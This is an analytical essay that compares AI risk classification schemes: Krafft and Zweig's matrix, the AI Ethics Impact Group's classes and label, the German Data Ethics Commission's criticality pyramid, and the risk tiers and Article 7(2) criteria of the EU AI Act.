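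VDE kept a safeguard for essential indicators. If a product gets a G on one of these, the whole criterion gets a G. But averaging the criteria then softens the result. Transparency has four criteria. A product could fail completely on one, perhaps the documentation of its data, and still get a C, because one G and three As average 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2.

The specification also has five values instead of six, because environmental sustainability is one of its three criteria for fairness. In the hiring example, the wasteful data centre would probably no longer matter, because a C for the environment and a B for each of the other two criteria average 1.33, which rounds to a B for fairness.

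A later project also took the context of use into account. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced a voluntary standard for AI systems below the high-risk threshold of the EU AI Act, which VDE had developed with partners including PwC Germany and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS. A "protection needs analysis" first determines which requirements matter most in the application. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the provider then rates those requirements with a VCIO catalogue. This sequence resembles the group's two steps, but providers carry out the whole assessment themselves, whereas the group wanted regulators to classify the uses.

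### Could a large neural network enter class 3?

Krafft and Zweig allow only explainable learning methods in class 3. They name linear and logistic regression, which add up weighted factors, and single decision trees, provided the data do not have too many dimensions. In 2019 they reported that researchers agreed the decisions of neural networks could not be explained, although work on explaining trained networks was under way. The AI Ethics Impact Group kept the restriction. It permits only decisions that humans can understand, and a panel of experts must be able to check all the information "within a reasonable time frame".

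Applied literally, this would exclude today's large neural networks from class 3, because no panel can follow a calculation through billions of parameters the way it can follow a decision tree. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but a plausible reason does not prove that the model reached the answer that way.

The other class 3 duties would be almost as hard to meet. Few inspection bodies could afford to repeat the training of a large model, and a company that rents a model from a supplier usually has no access to the training data. An operator in class 3 would have to choose a simpler method or do without an ADM system.

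The drawbacks of this rule depend on the use. Systems that recognise tumours in scans generally rely on neural networks, so a hospital might have to give up software that finds more cancers than its doctors do. Krafft and colleagues, who chose tumour recognition as an example for class 3, are more cautious and write that it "may" be necessary to use only models that humans can interpret.

The softer version is better for diagnosis. A tissue sample or the later course of the disease shows whether the system was right, so inspectors can count its mistakes without understanding each decision. The strict rule makes more sense for election adverts, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Inspectors can count how often each party's adverts appear, but they need to understand the decision to judge why a voter saw one advert and not another.

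### The ban in class 4, its exception and the way out

In their overview of the classes, Krafft and Zweig write that learning systems in class 4 should either not be used at all or be used only if a sufficiently large overall benefit provably outweighs the risk. They omit this exception from their fuller description a few pages later, where they add that society as a whole must discuss which systems it wants. They write that this may require new democratic procedures to settle who decides and what training and information those people need.

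The AI Ethics Impact Group dropped the exception. In its version, regulators "must prohibit" the use of an algorithmic decision-making component, and its example is autonomous weapons. Krafft and colleagues expect societies to find some uses inadmissible even with safeguards, but regard the exact line as open to debate. One of their disputed cases is political microtargeting, the aiming of adverts at narrowly defined groups of voters. Election adverts were in class 3 in 2019, so within two years a closely related use was being considered for a ban.

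It is also unclear which technology the group's ban covers. The description of class 4 first refers to systems that should not have a machine learning component, but the ban itself applies to any algorithmic decision-making (ADM) component. The second wording is much broader, because the group counts software with handwritten rules as ADM.

The difference matters for one of the group's examples, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power station. The possible harm is enormous, no person checks the decision, and people who live nearby cannot opt out. The group does not assign the shutdown system to a class, but these facts would put it in or near class 4, where the broader wording would forbid this safety device. The 2019 exception would allow it, since its benefit is easy to prove. A ban limited to machine learning would also allow it if engineers had written its rules by hand. The group's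 version is simpler to enforce, but it should include one of these two limits.

A developer can still avoid the ban by changing the planned use. The group requires the change to reduce potential harm, dependence or both enough to justify class 3. For an autonomous weapon, the developer might restrict it to shooting down incoming missiles, which reduces the harm, or require a soldier to approve each target, which reduces dependence by adding human control.

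The second change is easy to fake. A soldier who has two seconds to approve a target will probably press the button. Krafft and colleagues describe a similar loophole in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may escape the restriction by adding a marginal human step. The AI Ethics Impact Group asks for "meaningful human interaction" but offers no test of what is meaningful.

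Even a genuine change moves the weapon only to class 3, where humans must be able to understand its decisions. A strict regulator would still have to refuse the weapon if it uses a large neural network to recognise targets.

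## The matrix beside the German criticality pyramid and the EU AI Act

On 23 October 2019, nine months after Krafft and Zweig's report, Germany's Data Ethics Commission published a five-level scale of its own in an Opinion with 75 recommendations. The government had set up the commission in July 2018 and given it a year to draw up guidelines on data and algorithms. The commission proposed sorting algorithmic systems by "criticality", meaning their potential to cause harm, and drew the levels as a pyramid with harmless systems at the base and systems to be banned at the tip.

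| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the general quality rules for products |
| 2 | Some | A published risk assessment; information for supervisors; audits and checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, possibly a licence before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, possibly publication of the factors, their weights, the data and the model; a live interface for constant supervision |
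| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

Level 1 of the pyramid corresponds to class 0 of the matrix, and level 5 to class 4. Between these ends, the two scales differ in what they require. Krafft and Zweig's classes mostly govern what an operator must disclose, whereas the Data Ethics Commission would also let authorities license a system before anyone uses it. Krafft and Zweig want a test interface as early as class 1. The Data Ethics Commission would require an interface only at level 4, but supervisors could use it to watch the running system at any time.

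The pyramid also doesn't restrict any level to explainable methods. A neural network that the matrix would exclude from class 3 might therefore be allowed at level 4, although its operator could struggle to publish the weight of each factor. The pyramid's top level includes a "partial" ban, which leaves room for exceptions. Krafft and Zweig also left room for exceptions in 2019, but the AI Ethics Impact Group did not.

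The Data Ethics Commission wants mandatory "labelling" from level 2 upwards, meaning a notice that an algorithmic system is in use rather than grades like those on the AI Ethics Label.

### Likelihood and severity

The Data Ethics Commission determines criticality from the likelihood and severity of harm, two factors that the AI Ethics Impact Group refused to multiply. The umbrella argument does not quite apply here, because the Commission gives no formula either and asks legislators to develop an assessment scheme.

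The pyramid uses largely the same criteria as the matrix. Severity covers the rights at stake, the damage to individuals, the number of people affected and the harm to society. Likelihood depends partly on the algorithm's role in the decision, which resembles control in the matrix, and on whether the effects are reversible, which resembles redress. The Data Ethics Commission also considers whether the state runs the system and how much market power a private operator has, and both affect switchability.

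Reversibility fits badly under likelihood because, like redress, it mainly repairs harm after a mistake. The group's "dependence" is a better heading for it.

On human involvement the Data Ethics Commission is more exact than the group. It distinguishes three kinds of decision:

- In an algorithm-based decision, a person decides using information that the system has calculated.
- In an algorithm-driven decision, a person still decides, but the output restricts that person's real ability to choose.
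- In an algorithm-determined decision, the output takes effect automatically.

A soldier with two seconds to approve a target makes an algorithm-driven decision at best. The group's demand for "meaningful human interaction" needs a distinction like this, although someone would still have to work out how to tell the first two categories apart in practice.

One advantage of the matrix is that a product's position on the two axes shows a developer whether to make errors less damaging or to give people a way out. A developer who knows only that the product is at level 4 can tell how strict the rules will be, but not which of these changes to make.

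### Two descendants of the 2019 report

The original matrix is older than the pyramid, so the pyramid cannot have inspired it. The pyramid could have influenced the AI Ethics Impact Group's version of April 2020, but the group credits Krafft and Zweig for the scheme and does not list the Opinion in its bibliography.

There is better evidence for influence in the other direction. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* ("Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts", 2021), write that the Data Ethics Commission modelled its levels on Zweig and Krafft's, citing page 173 of the Commission's Opinion. Jessica Heesen had co-written the group's report with Krafft, so she knew the material well but was not a detached observer. The schemes themselves support their account, since both have five levels and both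 treat the harm to society as potentially larger than the sum of the harms to individuals. The pyramid and the group's matrix therefore seem to derive separately from Zweig and Krafft's report.

### The objection to two levels

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on AI that divided applications into high-risk and not high-risk. To count as high-risk, an application generally had to belong to a risky sector and be used in a risky way. Health care was such a sector, but a hospital's appointment software would normally not qualify, because a scheduling mistake rarely hurts anyone. A few uses, such as recruitment, would count as high-risk in any sector.

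The AI Ethics Impact Group called this division "an oversimplification". It proposed four or five levels, set by a few criteria that apply in every sector, and argued that these would make a sectoral approach mostly unnecessary. Its example of the recommendation algorithm supports this argument, because adverts for clothes, jobs and elections all belong to online advertising but carry very different risks. With only two levels, a regulator must treat job adverts like either election adverts or clothing adverts.

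In its reply to the white paper, the German government also asked for more than two risk levels, as Heesen and colleagues report. The consumer federation vzbv (2020) found that the plans in Brussels and Berlin fell well short of the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations, and it suspected heavy pressure from business.

Two levels give companies and regulators only one boundary to argue about, while five classes give them four. This counts in favour of two levels, since the group itself wanted legal certainty. But a mistake at a single boundary has greater consequences, because a misclassified company bears either every duty or none.

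### The tiers of the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Diagrams usually simplify the legal text into a pyramid with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits practices including social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, manipulation that causes significant harm, and, except for medical or safety reasons, emotion recognition at work or in schools. The police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few narrow purposes, such as searching for a missing person.

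Article 6 defines high-risk systems in two ways. One group consists of safety components and products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check under EU product law. The other consists of uses on a list in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and social benefits
- law enforcement
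- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, document the system and make human oversight possible.

Article 50 adds transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties are not a separate risk level, because a chatbot that interviews job applicants can be subject to both them and the high-risk rules. The Act contains hardly any specific duties for most other systems.

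The next table places some of the report's earlier examples under both schemes.

| Use | Class in the matrix | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing adverts | 0 | No high-risk duties |
| Web search | 1 | Not on the high-risk list |
| Targeted job adverts | 2 | High-risk |
| Election adverts | 3 | High-risk if the system is meant to influence how people vote |
| Breast cancer detection | 3 | High-risk if the software is a medical device that needs an outside check |
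| Autonomous weapons | 4 | Outside the Act, which excludes military systems |

The Act appears to satisfy the group's demand for four levels, but most of the objection still applies. The group wanted at least three classes between no regulation and prohibition. The Act has one demanding category there, plus transparency duties that depend more on the type of system than on the size of the risk. Job adverts and election adverts therefore carry broadly the same duties. The Act does not cover the group's only example for its highest class.

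The Act also differs from the group's scheme in who classifies a system. In the group's scheme, regulators assign each kind of use to a class. Under the Act, legislators wrote the list, and each provider decides whether its product is on it. A provider can also conclude that a product in a listed area is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents by type. The provider must record its reasons, and the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The exemption reintroduces something like the control factor, since a tool that only prepares a decision leaves more of it to a human.

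Borderline cases need guidance, and the Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready.

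### Article 7(2) and the dependence axis

The Act most resembles the matrix in its rules for changing the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission may add a use in one of the eight areas if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Article 7(2) sets out eleven criteria for judging this, several of which match the axes of the matrix.

| Matrix | Related criteria in Article 7(2) | Main difference |
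|---|---|---|
| Intensity of potential harm | How intense the harm could be; whether it could affect many people or one group disproportionately | The Act also counts harm that has already occurred |
| Control | How autonomously the system acts; whether a human can override it | Little |
| Switchability | Whether people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out; imbalance of power | The Act does not mention rival providers |
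| Redress | Whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse; whether EU law offers effective redress | The Act leaves out claims for damages, which the group includes |

The Act is stricter than the matrix about reversibility. It never counts an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to reverse, so a good complaints procedure cannot make a dangerous use look harmless on this criterion. This partly prevents a problem with the matrix, in which low dependence can offset severe harm.

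Article 7(2) also lists the size and likelihood of the benefits as a criterion separate from harm, so the European Commission can acknowledge that a use is both dangerous and valuable. Krafft and Zweig, by contrast, ran into difficulty when they let the supposed benefits of China's citizen score shift its position on the harm axis. The Act does not settle how much weight harm and benefits should each have, so a dangerous use could stay off the list because it is valuable.

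The Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, the conventional view that the group criticized. The eleven criteria in Article 7(2) serve a different purpose from the matrix's two axes. An assessor could place any use on the matrix, while a company under the Act checks its list of high-risk uses and never has to apply the criteria to its product. This is easier for the company, but a harmful new use outside the eight listed areas is not regulated as high-risk until legislators amend the Act itself.

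### Did the German proposals shape the Act?

Christiane Wendehorst, who co-chaired the Data Ethics Commission, said in *Datenethikkommission revisited* (2024) that EU legislators had been guided by the commission's theoretical concepts, including the criticality pyramid. She knew the commission's Opinion as well as anybody, but she also had an interest in its success, and her slides cite no document from the legislators.

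Wendehorst's earlier assessment, in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, was more reserved. She found many of the Opinion's points reflected in the 2021 draft, but warned that a similar pyramid in similar colours should not distract from "very important differences". The draft relied on sectors, mostly let providers assess themselves, and gave affected people neither individual rights nor explanations. The final Act partly addresses the last complaint by letting people demand an explanation of certain decisions that rest on a high-risk system.

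The dates are consistent with her claim, because the Data Ethics Commission called for an EU regulation on algorithmic systems in all sectors 18 months before the European Commission proposed one. If both Wendehorst and Heesen are right, some of Krafft and Zweig's ideas reached the Act through the pyramid.

The phrase "dependent on the outcome" in Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act is very close to the group's "dependence on the decision", but the likeness alone is weak evidence that the matrix influenced the Act. The drafters could have taken the idea from elsewhere. EU data protection law, for example, already treated consent as doubtful where people have no real choice.

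### Heesen's two dimensions

Heesen and colleagues wrote their 2021 paper for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, in response to the European Commission's draft. They welcomed the draft's criteria but wanted each case assessed in its context, whereas the draft relied partly on a list of areas. They arranged the criteria along two dimensions that closely resemble the axes of the matrix. The first is the possibility and extent of harm to human life and other important legal interests, and the second is the individual's freedom of action.

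To the draft's criteria for freedom of action they added three:

- whether people can configure the system or opt out
- whether they understand enough to make a real choice
- whether the market offers alternatives

The second addition improves on the group's switchability. Heesen and colleagues would regulate a service more strictly if customers are free to reject it but don't know what it does with personal data. They also distinguish between undoing the harm and correcting the software. Both are possible after a mistaken online order, because the customer can return the goods, but after a fatal error by a car's safety system, engineers can only correct the software.

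Unlike the AI Ethics Impact Group, Heesen and colleagues count probability as part of the harm dimension. Since nobody knows the true probability for most AI systems, they suggest using the number of users and the frequency of use instead. They also include how long a dangerous situation lasts and how well people can contain it. Containing it is harder when a system passes its errors on to others.

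The number of users is a poor measure of risk. Suppose 10 million people each use one system once, with a one in a million chance of harm, and 1,000 people each use another once, with a one in a hundred chance. Each system would harm about ten people. Counting only users would make the first seem 10,000 times as risky, even though each user of the second is much more likely to be harmed.

Heesen and colleagues acknowledged that criticality greatly simplifies complex situations and that the harm from AI systems is hard to foresee or estimate. They concluded that research could so far support concrete categories or levels only to a very limited extent, although Heesen had helped to propose five classes a year earlier. They still considered the approach promising as one safeguard among several, and wanted accessible complaints procedures to supplement it once a system is in use.

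### A mark instead of grades

The AI Act has no counterpart to the AI Ethics Label. A high-risk system that meets the requirements carries the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in the EU. The marking shows that the provider declares the product compliant, but buyers cannot use it to compare how fair or transparent two recruiting tools are.

The AI Ethics Impact Group had warned against something similar in 2020. It feared that the white paper's mention of labelling could lead to "simple kitemark schemes", which certify a product without grading it. It wanted the European Commission to give the group's graded label a status like that of the energy label.

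The Act also relies less on outside assessors than the group, which provisionally wanted them for grades A to D. For most uses in Annex III, providers check their own compliance, and only some biometric systems need assessment by an independent body.

### Models without a single context

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not fit on the matrix. An assessor can place a use on it, but the same model may write clothing adverts and rank job applicants. The AI Ethics Impact Group suggested that manufacturers consider the range of expected applications and decide for which risk classes to market a system. This advice suits a company that sells credit-scoring software, but the developer of a language model cannot list the uses that millions of customers will find for it.

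The AI Act has separate rules for these models, which began to apply in August 2025. Providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing for safety, reporting incidents and protecting the models against theft or attack. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Wendehorst therefore showed the risk of "generality" as a separate category beside the pyramid.

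This arrangement resembles the group's two steps in one respect: some duties apply to the model before anyone has chosen a use, and others apply to the use. A company that turns a language model into a recruiting tool must therefore also meet the high-risk rules. But the calculation threshold does not measure how much harm a use could do or how far people depend on it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must test it for systemic risks even if every customer uses it for clothing adverts, which the matrix would put in class 0.
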